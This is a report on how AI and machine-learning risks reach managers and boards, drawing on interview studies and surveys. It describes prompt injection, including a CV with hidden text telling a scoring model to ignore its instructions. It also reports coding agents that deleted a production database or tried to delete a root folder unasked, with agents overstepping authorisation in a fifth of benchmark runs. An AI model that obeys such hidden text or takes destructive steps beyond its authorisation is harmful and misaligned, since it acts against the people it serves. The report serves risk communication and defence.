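# Communicating AI and Machine Learning Risks to Managers and Boards: Obstacles and Approaches

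## What is a model-level risk, and who decides whether to pay for protection?

Companies use machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, to screen job applicants, catch fraud, set prices and answer customers. The engineers who build or secure these systems know some of the ways they go wrong, but managers and directors usually control the money for protection. Most of them have no training in machine learning, so someone has to explain the danger to them and ask for funds. Research on how to do that comes mostly from general cybersecurity, and few studies have tested communication about AI risk on managers.

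A model-level risk is the chance of harm from how a trained model behaves or how people can manipulate it, as opposed to ordinary faults in the software and networks around it. For example, suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications. If an applicant works out which false answers raise the score and gives them, the lender loses money even though every password and server worked as intended. An intruder who steals an administrator's password and copies the customer database is an ordinary cybersecurity problem, because the theft doesn't involve the model.

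Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit a model's inputs, training data or outputs, and of defences against them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out the field's vocabulary in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They do not cover failures that involve no adversary, such as inaccuracy. Model-level risk includes these failures too, because a model can cause harm without being attacked.

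### Four kinds of attack

Evasion means altering an input so that a model gives the wrong answer. ID.me, a face recognition service that US state agencies used to check people claiming unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. The figure doesn't show how many attempts worked. US federal prosecutors said a New Jersey man later succeeded, using wigs and fake driving licences to get past the service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

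Real attackers may not use the method that most research on evasion studies, which is to compute changes to an image too small for a human to notice. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake web pages that collect passwords), in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. Someone can therefore explain evasion to a manager accurately without the mathematics.

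Poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. Poisoning is harder than evasion because the attacker needs some control over the training process. Attackers had some control over the training of Gmail's filter because Google kept updating it on newly received mail. To judge whether poisoning is a realistic risk, a manager could start by asking where the training data comes from and how often the model learns from it.

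In extraction, an attacker queries a model to copy it or to recover information about its training data. If a company has spent heavily on a pricing model and sells access to it by the query, a competitor can open an account, submit many inputs, record the answers and train a substitute on them. The substitute will not be an exact copy, but it may perform about as well. Researchers first demonstrated this kind of theft on several online machine learning services. Extraction can also harm the people whose records are in the training data. An attacker may be able to tell whether a particular person's record was included, and that alone is a serious disclosure if the data comes from patients with a rare disease.

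Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model acts for the attacker. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a language model to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may comply.

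David C reports that many security professionals liken this to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. The comparison is misleading because programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat whatever the visitor types as data, never as a command. A language model doesn't separate the two. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the recruiter's and the candidate's, so there may never be a complete fix.

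### Harm without an attacker

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose and carry out actions, such as sending email or running commands on a server. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports the account of the founder of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use for their bookings. A coding agent deleted the company's production database without being asked to, and the rental firms temporarily lost access to customer records, which is the part that matters to a business. When the founder demanded an explanation, the agent generated a reply saying that it had been trying to fix a credential mismatch and should have asked first. That reply is also model output, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

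Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often AI agents do things the user has not authorised. They used 286 simulated office, shopping, medical and other tasks, developed from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations, and more reasoning effort barely changed the average. In matched comparisons, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures that nobody had planted to mislead them (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%).

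I would not read 19.2% as the chance that an agent oversteps on a normal working day, and I don't think a board should either, because the tasks are based on cases where an agent had already gone wrong, and each contains a pressure that might make it do so again. User reports have a different weakness, since people write them when they are annoyed, but they show the same failure. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies such reports and counts 498 cases of agents going beyond the intended scope of a task and 276 of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking, compared with 81 of agents asking when they should have proceeded.

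### Why a firewall does not settle the matter

The security a company already pays for protects its models from some things, and a manager may reasonably point this out when told of these risks. A firewall filters network traffic, and access control determines who may use which system. But both do little against an attacker who is a customer, because customers are allowed to use the system.

In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and uses its normal interface. Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks the most practical kind, and note that recent evasion techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. To a company that sells predictions online, those queries look like ordinary business because they come from a valid account, in the right format, and perhaps with payment. Prompt injection requires even less access, because the attacker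 can send an email or a CV and let the company's own system fetch it.

Technical staff miss this too. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers about adversarial machine learning. One worked for a firm that offered its models through a public interface, and believed that only someone who had broken into the firm's internal systems could carry out an evasion attack. Another, in banking, thought the models were protected because the security team would be the first line of defence, although clients could query models trained on sensitive financial data.

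Agents create a different problem for access control. The permission to delete files is either on or off, but a user's instruction in ordinary language ("suggest which of these I could delete") leaves room for interpretation. An administrator should withdraw the permission if the agent never needs it. If the agent sometimes needs it, the agent has to judge when the user wants files deleted. Restricting what a language model can do while it handles outsiders' text is still among the better protections against prompt injection, because it limits the damage when an injection succeeds.

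Defences inside the model are also available, but they have drawbacks. Adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples with the correct answers to the training data, makes evasion harder but requires extra computing and usually reduces accuracy on normal inputs. Limits on the number of queries slow extraction down, though a determined and well-funded attacker can get round them. An honest funding request must therefore describe a reduction in risk that requires money and may make the product slightly worse, which is harder to sell than a complete fix.

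### From the machine learning team to the board

Suppose the lender described at the beginning also sells its credit scores to other firms through an online interface. Its machine learning team worries that a client could extract customer data from the model, and wants $80,000 a year for a training method that limits how much anyone can learn about a single customer from the model's answers. The method will make the scores a little less accurate. Companies divide decision-making powers differently, and one person may hold several of these powers in a small company, but a large company would commonly handle the request as follows.

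The machine learning team can choose how to build and test the model within its budget and requirements. It knows the data and the accuracy figures but often knows little about attacks, and what it does know can be muddled. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups, some of whom switched from evasion to cryptographic keys mid-sentence. The team usually can't decide to sell a less accurate product. Several people interviewed by Mink and colleagues said that clients or management set the project's requirements and were unlikely to know or care about adversarial machine learning. This evidence about managers is second-hand, since the study did not interview managers as such, and it recruited participants through a freelancing platform.

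The security team can test systems, set technical rules and, in some companies, delay a release. It knows about intruders, networks and accounts but may know very little about the model. The interviewee in banking described the information security team as "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with it.

The security team reports to the CISO, the chief information security officer, who is responsible for the whole organisation's information security. The CISO can fund the request by taking money from something else in the security budget, and can usually accept minor risks on the company's behalf. The CISO has the best overview of the threats to the company but depends on other people for the details of any one model. If the security and machine learning teams have never talked to each other, the CISO may receive a request about an attack that the security team can't explain,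 on a model whose exposure to outsiders the machine learning team has never considered.

Executives, such as the finance chief and the head of the lending business, can find more money, delay a launch, accept a loss of accuracy, or leave the risk in place. They know what the product earns and what clients were promised, but usually not how a model leaks data. The choice about accuracy belongs with them because it is a choice about revenue. One interviewed practitioner, who worked on government finance, made the case for refusing to lose accuracy, saying that a bank does not want to lose money and accuracy matters a great deal to it, so the security people should adapt.

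The board of directors, which oversees the company's management, would rarely vote on an $80,000 item. It approves the overall budget and strategy, decides how much risk the company should bear, and can ask management difficult questions. Its non-executive directors do not work in the company and learn about most of its risks from papers that management prepares.

People along this chain discuss the request in a small vocabulary from risk management. Likelihood is the chance that an incident happens within some period, usually a year. Impact is the harm it does if it happens, whether in money, in lost customers or in injury. The expected annual loss is the average yearly cost of the risk, in the simplest case

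expected annual loss = yearly chance of an incident × cost of the incident.

If the lender puts the chance of a leak at 5% a year and the cost at $4 million, the expected annual loss is $200,000. Both figures are invented, and for model-level risks the likelihood especially is often little better than a guess. A defence that halves the chance saves an average of $100,000 a year and costs $80,000 a year, so it looks worth buying. But if the less accurate scores lose the lender more than $20,000 a year in business, the defence is no longer worth buying on these figures.

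Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that an organisation has decided to accept. An organisation can't set it from expected loss alone. A 0.1% yearly chance of losing $200 million has the same expected annual loss as the lender's leak, $200,000, but a company that could absorb a $4 million loss might not survive a $200 million one. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because it depends on the organisation and the use. For prompt injection, David C wants the people who own the risk to know that some of it will remain whatever defences they buy. If the system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. Executives must then decide whether to run the system at all, and the price of a defence has little bearing on that decision.

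### To inform, to persuade, to obtain a decision

Someone who presents such a risk may want to inform, to persuade, or to obtain a decision. Informing means giving the listener a correct understanding of what can happen and how. Persuading means convincing the listener that the company ought to act. Obtaining a decision means that someone with the authority to do so commits money, changes or stops the project, or accepts the risk on the record.

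Understanding a risk, agreeing with defences and acting do not always go together in practice, as interviews by Mink and colleagues illustrate. After the interviewers explained adversarial machine learning, several practitioners wanted to learn more, while others still regarded it as outside their field. Participants were open to defences but saw no prospect of building them, because deadlines were tight, experts were expensive and some employers would not give up accuracy. One person had obtained privacy certifications because big clients wanted to see them, which shows that a company can act on a requirement without anyone being persuaded by an argument.

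Persuasion can also succeed on false information. A buyer who believes a vendor's promise to "stop" prompt injection may sign the contract the same day despite having misunderstood the risk. A finance chief who fully understands the lender's problem, however, might decline to spend the $80,000 because the loss of accuracy costs more than the protection saves. The presenter has then informed the finance chief well without persuading them, and the company may be no worse off.

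Experiments on risk communication differ in which of these outcomes they measure. If managers report more concern after a presentation, that doesn't show whether they understood the attack or whether their company then spent anything on protection.

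## Why do technical teams often raise no alarm?

Before the lender's finance chief can turn down a request for $80,000, someone on the machine learning team has to know that a model can leak customer records, find out whether this one does, and have someone to tell. Interviews with practitioners suggest that at least one of these conditions is often not met, and then managers never hear of the risk.

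Mink and colleagues give the most detailed account of why technical teams often raise no alarm. They interviewed 21 people who had worked on predictive models, such as sales forecasts and image classifiers. Nearly half did not know of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence against it. They recruited the interviewees through the freelancing platform Upwork and left security and privacy out of the advertisement so that it wouldn't mainly attract people who already cared about them.

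Freelancers aged 23 to 37 don't represent the profession, so these proportions aren't estimates for it. Mink and colleagues wanted to find obstacles, not to count them. They found that practitioners rarely came across the subject, couldn't assess the risk to their own models, and worked for companies whose structures and goals favoured other work.

### Practitioners rarely come across the subject

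Several interviewees thought security applied to data and not to models. They knew that training data could be sensitive but hadn't realized that a model trained on the data could reveal it. One regarded computer science and cybersecurity as completely separate fields.

Machine learning changes too fast for anyone to follow all of it, so practitioners mostly learn what a project, an employer or a degree requires. For the interviewees, that rarely included adversarial machine learning. Only one, a defence contractor, could recall an assigned task that explicitly involved it, and even there the clients often didn't ask for it. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. Three interviewees had come across the subject at university, and each could name at least one threat to a real system, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Others had heard of it by chance, on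 a podcast or on Reddit.

Interviewees relied on colleagues to recommend courses and explain difficult papers, but only the defence contractor had colleagues who specialised in the security of machine learning. Another interviewee's company held lunchtime talks where teams presented their work to each other, but the interviewee said that no one had ever given one on security.

A larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), also found that few practitioners know the subject. Of its 139 respondents, many of whom were approached through online communities, 82% said they knew machine learning, but only 34.5% said they knew security and 28.7% adversarial machine learning. Those who knew adversarial machine learning were more concerned about attacks and reported more protective measures in their organisations. The survey also included an invented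 attack, and the knowledgeable respondents were not significantly more worried about it than the rest, so their concern doesn't look like general nervousness. But the concern may have come before the knowledge, because people who are worried about attacks have a reason to read about them.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, report that concern about adversarial attacks was linked to a background in security but not to one in machine learning. This would be a problem for companies, because the people closest to the model would be no more likely than others to worry about these attacks. However, the survey covered only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so the result is weak evidence.

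Even security teams may know little about attacks on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a study by Microsoft staff, drew on interviews with a model developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations (in some, one person did both jobs). Ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity, yet only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One security analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". All 28 organisations called the security of their AI systems important to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

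### They cannot tell whether their own model is at risk

A practitioner who has heard of extraction can tell a manager little without knowing whether the company's own model is exposed to it. Only one of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had tested a model for such weaknesses before anything went wrong. The others measured accuracy, which doesn't show how a model behaves when someone tries to fool it. One data scientist did promise colleagues a treat if they could break the model with any input they liked. That is a sensible start and may catch crude tricks, but it's unlikely to find an attack computed against the model.

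None of the interviewees monitored their models for attacks after release. Some compared recent data with last month's, or waited for clients to complain about errors. These habits might reveal poisoning that ruins the model's accuracy, but would probably miss a handful of evasive inputs. Such a team doesn't know whether anyone has ever attacked its model. If a manager asks, "We haven't seen anything" sounds much more reassuring than "We don't know", and practitioners find it reassuring too. One start-up employee whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed worked on a service where users could upload images, and said poisoning wasn't really a concern because the company had not observed much of it yet.

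People may also drop a concern before telling anyone else because they misunderstand what access an attack requires. The interviewee whose firm had a public interface named evasion as a concern, but wrongly thought it required a break-in. Since an intruder could do worse things once inside, the interviewee concluded that evasion shouldn't be much of a problem. The interviewee in banking who relied on the security team was both a manager and a data scientist, and so well placed to pass a warning up, but was "not that concerned".

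Such ideas are hard to correct with a short explanation. Towards the end of each interview, Mink and colleagues defined adversarial machine learning and gave examples. During this introduction, several people formed the same misconceptions about what an attacker needs and which defences work, and only a detailed discussion cleared them up.

Doubts about attackers were common at the start-ups too. Of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues spoke to, seven questioned whether real attackers had the motive or the ability, and nine believed that techniques they already used worked as defences. Some may have been right by accident, because a few companies had people check data or retrained their models to improve quality, which can also make an attack harder. Bieringer and colleagues did not test whether any of these measures worked. Eight of the 15 held managing positions, so in a small company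 the person who dismisses the risk may also be the manager who ought to hear about it.

### Some teams have little to report

Technical teams may have a sound reason to raise no alarm. When respondents to the survey by Grosse and colleagues called an attack irrelevant, they often explained that attackers couldn't get the access they needed. For poisoning, the most common reason, given by 14 people, was that outsiders had no access to the training data. One respondent's company collected its data in its own clinical studies. For extraction, several said that outsiders couldn't query the model. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) similarly suggests that earlier studies may have found low concern because companies give outsiders little access to their models, which leaves few ways to attack them.

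This is a good objection to treating every quiet team as negligent, but it holds only if the practitioners are right about access, and the interviewee with the public interface was wrong. Grosse and colleagues had to rely on what their respondents told them. A manager can check the claim without any mathematics by asking who can send the model inputs, see its answers, and supply its data. The lender sells its scores online, so its team can't make this argument.

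Known attacks were also rare. In the survey, 24 of the 139 respondents said their AI systems had been circumvented, but only five described a case that clearly involved the model. Two of the five concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and those respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In one plainly deliberate case, employees of a partner company who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. An interviewee told Bieringer and colleagues about seeing many ordinary criminals exploit gaps in AI systems for fraud, probably without knowing that the technique had a name.

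About half of the survey's respondents rated an attack within the next 12 months as unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% rated one as likely or very likely. Both groups had little evidence for their ratings, since few teams in the interviews monitored their models. Kumar and colleagues had reported that practitioners regard such attacks as futuristic. Grosse and colleagues could not confirm this, but they note that the two surveys were two to three years apart.

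### Nobody has the job

Even a practitioner who understands an attack may see only part of it. Poisoned data enters during collection, might be stopped during cleaning or training, and causes damage that appears once the product is in use. At the companies described to Mink and colleagues, different teams often handled these stages and knew little of each other's work. Several interviewees considered their data safe because it came from inside the company or from a client, without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

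The interviewees also did not know who was responsible for protecting the model. When asked about defences, different interviewees named a security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff and the company's owner. Only one knew of a team dedicated to the problem. Some acted out of a sense of duty, like the engineer who removed private information from a dataset without being asked, but others kept to their assigned tasks.

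Security staff also passed the responsibility on. Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts expected popular machine learning libraries to be secure against manipulation already, perhaps because large companies such as Google and Facebook publish them. One organisation rented its machine learning from a cloud provider and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. At the start-ups, four of the 15 interviewees held someone else responsible, such as the client or another team. If staff in the same company hold beliefs like these, the machine learning team waits for the security team, the security team trusts the supplier, and nobody warns the CISO.

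A warning also creates work for the person who gives it. Besides the tight deadlines and the loss of accuracy, there was the expense: the defence contractor thought an adequate defence would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Interviewees said they would look for a ready-made defence in a Python package or on their cloud platform, but none of them knew of one. Most organisations in the Microsoft study were no better equipped. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction says 25 of 28, but its own table supports the lower figure.)

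Some practitioners do try to raise the alarm, and their difficulty seems to be communicating the risks rather than recognizing them. When Grosse and colleagues asked respondents about the most pressing security challenges in their daily work, eight answers were about communicating risks, and one respondent wrote of "convincing stakeholders of the risks".

### Language models and agents

These four studies are dated, since they appeared between 2020 and 2023 and mostly describe predictive models. Many teams now build products on language models that read text from strangers and act on it, so a team that once had no outside access to worry about may now have plenty. Nobody appears to have repeated any of the studies with the same questions, so it's impossible to say how much awareness has grown. Newer research covers different people and questions, but it suggests that ignorance explains less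 of the silence than it used to, at least among specialists.

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security operations centres, which watch an organisation's systems for intrusions, about using language models in the centres' own work. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026. The researchers presented five risks, such as invented answers and leaks of private data, and deliberately left out ways of attacking a model. Participants still kept bringing up prompt injection and poisoning, unlike the analyst who found such attacks futuristic. But the researchers had selected people with experience of language models and asked about tools for security staff, so the interviews don't show whether these people warn the teams that build their companies' products.

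The closest current counterpart to the Upwork interviews is *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 IBM developers from different product teams about the risks of the AI agents they were building. Fourteen raised the danger that an agent would leak intellectual property or personal data, and ten mentioned attacks on, or damage to, the tools and data an agent can reach. In one case the cybersecurity team noticed an agent trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a machine, and told the developers.

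Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already worked on such risks, so their awareness says nothing about developers in general. The study is more useful for seeing what still gets in the way once people are aware:

| Obstacle | Developers who described it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Engineering cost of protective measures | 22 |
| Limited ownership of some risks | 15 |
| Lack of mature protective measures | 13 |
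| Loss of agent performance | 12 |
| Competing business priorities | 10 |
| Difficulty assessing the risk | 10 |
| Lack of guidance in a new field | 9 |
| Time pressure | 9 |

The counts cover only people who mentioned an obstacle in conversation, so more may have faced it. The freelancers would have recognised most of the list. One developer, whose agent worked on legal and compliance questions, said there was almost no way to call an answer correct or incorrect, which makes it hard to tell a manager how often the agent fails. Another said, "I'm the tech guy", and left what could not be made reproducible to the organisation. A third depended on a tool with a vulnerability that the team responsible for the tool didn't consider a priority.

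Seventeen developers had a newer worry, that the protective measures themselves behaved inconsistently, since many use a language model to check another model's work. Confidence in better models can also make developers less concerned. One developer gave less priority to a type of error partly because the team's agents no longer made it, especially with larger models.

Developers prioritized risks that threatened the product's performance, user adoption or regulatory compliance. The IBM developers already knew about the risks and worked at a company with an AI ethics board, but they still described protection as competing with their main work. Training alone may therefore not be enough to get teams to raise warnings, and a team could easily leave a model-level risk unreported if it doesn't visibly hurt the product.

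### When the alarm is somebody's job

Some companies employ a red team, people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did such work on generative AI or worked closely with it, and found that companies often brought red teams in late. Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and perhaps a missed launch.

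One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid a lot of trouble later. Another tester's team got into a weather prediction system through a back door and paused the sensors connected to it. The team also generated fake disaster reports, which leaders at first thought they might use for promotion on social media. Later the leaders were furious and ordered the team to halt the attacks. According to this tester, the defenders had no way to fix the weakness.

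Red teams also tended to have little standing in the company. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns, who would be unlikely to insist that a director delay a product.

These accounts come from one side of the dispute. Ren and colleagues recruited some participants through other participants, and more than half had under a year's experience, so the interviews can't show how common such interference is. They still show that a clean test report may mean little. An executive who receives one could ask when the testing started, what the testers were not allowed to attack, and whether anyone stopped them early.

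### Who answers for AI?

Companies could give staff a clearer place to take a warning by making one executive accountable for AI governance, meaning the rules and oversight for a company's use of AI. Figures from October 2026 suggest that most have done so, though which executive is accountable varies between companies. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey by IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, which recruits executives. The two firms asked 514 CISOs who had primary accountability for AI governance. Between 15% and 19%, depending on company size, said no single executive did.

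The CISO's own share falls steeply as companies grow, as the table shows. The chief information officer (CIO) runs a company's information technology.

| Company's yearly revenue | CISOs surveyed | CISO accountable | CIO accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% |

In the largest companies, the job most often belonged to a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%). That group had only 73 respondents, so the lead over the CIO is about three people.

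The headline slightly overstates the answers. "No single executive" may mean that nobody is accountable, or that two executives or a committee share the task. Sharing can work if a data scientist with a worrying test result knows whom to call. AI governance also covers matters beyond model security, such as fairness and permitted uses, so an executive can be accountable for all of it without ever having asked whether a client could extract the training data.

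A head of AI security would be the more obvious person to ask. Of the companies with at least $10 billion in revenue, 65% had assigned someone to this role, but only 18% had made it a separate job. Of those below $1 billion, 38% combined it with another job and 6% had a dedicated post. Artico recruits for senior security posts, so it benefits when companies think they need more of them, but that is no reason to dismiss the figures. A bigger limitation is that the survey doesn't show whether developers know these people exist. IBM had an ethics board and governance software, yet 15 of the 35 developers described some risks as outside their control or responsibility.

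Boards were further behind. Only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of the others had fully set up a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI.

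## How do boards and executives hear about risk and decide on it?

Few companies have a board committee for AI, so a warning about a model will often have to reach the directors through the existing route for cybersecurity risks. Researchers know about this route mainly from interviews with the people who use it. The three main studies concern cybersecurity in general and don't deal with attacks on models, so applying them to model-level risk takes some inference.

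Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse (2025), in *Where Are We On Cyber?*, studied how boards and executives at some of the UK's largest companies hear about cybersecurity risk. They interviewed 18 people: six executives, four non-executive directors, five CISOs and three consultants. Nine of the 18 sat on boards. The interviews took place in the first half of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The researchers found their first participants through a research programme co-funded by the National Cyber Security Centre, so the sample probably leans towards people who take security seriously, and other boards may well do worse.

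### The route to the board

In most of these companies the CISO reported to the chief information officer. Security reports commonly went through a committee of executives and then to the board's risk or audit committee, which condensed them for the full board. All 18 participants said committees did most of the cybersecurity oversight. One executive described four levels of committee and said the board saw only some of the figures the CISO used to run security.

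Suppose the lender's CISO mentions in a report that clients might extract customer data from the credit model. At each level, someone has to weigh this risk against ransomware, unpatched servers and stolen passwords when deciding what to keep, so it can be left out even if no one wants to hide it.

The person who knows most about the risk may not be at the board meeting either. One CISO prepared the material for the finance chief, who had no IT background. The finance chief presented it to the board and brought back the directors' questions. The CISO thought this worked really well, because the finance chief could put security in a bigger perspective and take out the jargon. But a director with an awkward follow-up question may have to wait for the answer. Another participant, an executive who also chaired boards, always expected the chief executive to report on cybersecurity and saw a problem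 if the chief executive couldn't. A third said some chief executives looked horrified at the idea of letting their CISO near the board.

Other companies gave the CISO more direct access to the board. One CISO met with the audit committee chair before every board meeting to go through the details and plan how to bring out the right issues. For a CISO explaining a new kind of risk, such a meeting would probably be more useful than an extra slide, because the chair can then ask about the risk if other board members don't.

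Boards mostly heard about audit results, crisis exercises and penetration tests, in which testers have permission to try to break into the company's systems. They also received comparisons with competitors and counts of attacks. These reports can be accurate and still leave out risks to the machine learning model. A penetration test of the lender's network might not cover model extraction, so the directors could read an excellent result and not learn about the risk that worries the machine learning team.

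### How much time the subject gets

Regular briefings are now normal, at least in larger companies. IANS's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that 95% of 663 CISOs surveyed in North America in 2025 regularly updated their boards. Some 60% engaged with the full board, and about 35% only with a committee.

Boards have little time to hear about risk. IT Brew's *CISOs are meeting with board leaders, but are they being heard?* (2026) reports that 51% of the CISOs who met their boards quarterly had between 15 and 30 minutes, and one in four had less than 15. Even 30 minutes a quarter is only two hours a year for everything from phishing to backups. One non-executive director told Opdenbusch and colleagues that a board had about 16 hours a year to oversee the whole company.

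Smaller companies give their CISOs less access to the board. In a poll of 363 security professionals at small and mid-sized companies, reported by IT Brew (2025), about 20% met the full board at least twice a year and 40% met it quarterly, which leaves roughly 40% with less contact or none. The 95% figure also counts CISOs who update only a committee, so the two results are compatible. CISOs at large companies can lack access too. The first CISO of OSI Group, a food supplier with more than 20,000 employees, started in 2018 and took 11 months to get into the boardroom.

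Some CISOs have gained more time with their boards. Dave MacKinnon, chief security officer of the software company N-able, had 30 minutes with the board about four years ago and now has 90 minutes every quarter with its cybersecurity committee. At a meeting in February 2026, MacKinnon discussed the company's data centres in the Middle East, which the conflict in Iran had made potential targets. MacKinnon explained, in terms that required no knowledge of how data centres work, that if a bomb hit a site, the company would lose operations there but could move the work to another data centre.

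Nick Kakolowski, who directs research on CISOs at IANS, recommends moving routine figures into the background papers to leave time for questions, rather than holding longer meetings. This is sensible when the subject is familiar, but a CISO who has to explain extraction from scratch, and why the firewall doesn't stop it, may use up 15 minutes before anyone can ask a question.

### What the board decides

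Boards rarely decide anything about cybersecurity except how much to spend on it. Eleven of the 18 people in the British interviews said that setting the budget was the only such decision their boards took part in. One CISO, after two or three years at a company, could not recall doing anything because the board had dictated it. Another said the directors always asked whether they were providing enough money. A third had to explain to the board that the security team needed less money and more challenging questions.

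Approving a budget is a poor way to decide how to handle many model-level risks. The lender's board could add $80,000 to the security budget without ever discussing whether less accurate scores are acceptable, or whether the company should sell access to a model trained on its customers' records. Opdenbusch and colleagues suggest that boards could make more concrete decisions about risk, such as which countries the company may store data in, or how long an outage it can tolerate. Deciding who may query a sensitive model would be similar, and would require some understanding of the business but very little mathematics.

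Risk appetite should link the budget to such decisions. Seven participants used the term, but nobody explained how a board decided on the right level for cybersecurity. The clearest example came from an executive who asked whether the company would pay a ransom in bitcoin, and whether it should hold bitcoin in advance. One non-executive director said boards don't always understand the concept.

Executives have more say over individual risks. One CISO said that executives, not non-executive directors, decide what is tolerable. But executives can also delay decisions. One executive warned that companies sometimes keep asking for more data to avoid deciding, while others have no data and don't understand their risks. A request about a new type of attack is easy to postpone this way because the team could always run another test first.

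CISOs seem to have little say over money. SecurityBrief's *CISOs brief boards often but lack strategic influence* (2026) reports that only 10% of CISOs in the IANS survey influence financial decisions and 15% take part directly in setting strategy. Opdenbusch and colleagues, however, conclude that the CISO often holds the power in dealings with the board. Both can be true, because a CISO can largely control what directors learn about security and still need someone else's approval to spend money. The 10% is also hard to interpret without knowing what counts as influence, since a CISO whose budget request passes unchanged has arguably influenced a financial decision.

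Directors are often unsure whether cybersecurity spending is worthwhile. In a survey of 330 non-executive directors by the advisory firm Gartner (2025), only 10% were strongly confident in the value of their companies' spending. Gartner described the other 90% as lacking "a measure of confidence", which overstates the result, because some of them may have been fairly confident. Still, a board whose main decision is how much to spend ought to have a better idea of whether the amount is right.

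### Oversight in form and in substance

A board can receive reports, ask questions and take advice from consultants without finding out whether management has the risk under control. In *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) call this symbolic oversight. The directors follow the accepted procedures, but with little effect. In substantive oversight, directors can judge for themselves what management tells them and challenge it when it looks wrong.

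Lowry and colleagues found that directors can be sincere about symbolic oversight, which earlier research mostly treated as a show for outsiders. Directors who are unsure how to oversee cybersecurity look to regulators, other boards and professional associations, and copy what they find. Asking the CISO questions is one accepted practice, but a director who takes a question from an association's list and can't tell a good answer from a bad one learns very little by asking it.

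For this field study, published in *Management Science*, researchers interviewed 20 directors, 11 executives responsible for cybersecurity and seven consultants who advise boards. Five of the directors had expertise in cybersecurity. Two cases show the difference this expertise could make.

One expert director, who also worked as a chief information officer, suggested an independent review of the company's security. The other directors asked what the worry was, and the director replied, in effect, that they couldn't know without a review. The company's CISO later admitted that without this push the company would not have had the review, and might never have adopted its scale for rating how well developed its security was. The CISO called the push "a kick in the ass" and one of the better things that had happened to the team.

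A director without expertise made a similar effort at another company, meeting the chief information officer and the CISO every two months to go through security in detail. The director found it "pretty overwhelming". According to the chief information officer, the meetings amounted to three or four hours of training. They may prove useful later, but at the time they took up the executives' hours without improving security.

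### What directors with expertise did differently

Interviewees said that expertise mattered most after the first question. One consultant pointed out that anyone can download a list of opening questions, but the next four depend on the CISO's answers. Suppose a director asks whether the lender's credit model is secure, and the CISO says that only authorised clients can use it. The danger here comes from those clients, who might extract customer records by querying the model. A director who knows about extraction would therefore ask how many queries a client can make and whether anyone has tried to recover records that way. Without that knowledge, a director may find the CISO's answer reassuring.

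Boards without expertise also tended to depend on the CISO to tell them how to oversee the CISO. Nearly all the CISOs in the study described educating their directors. Some also explained what a good security programme should look like and chose what the board should see, and one gave the board a list of questions to ask. Lowry and colleagues call this circular governance, because the person being supervised sets the terms of the supervision. This can happen with good intentions on all sides, since a helpful CISO will tell the board what to ask if it doesn't know.

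The groups disagreed about whether any of this was a problem. The table gives the share of each group that answered yes.
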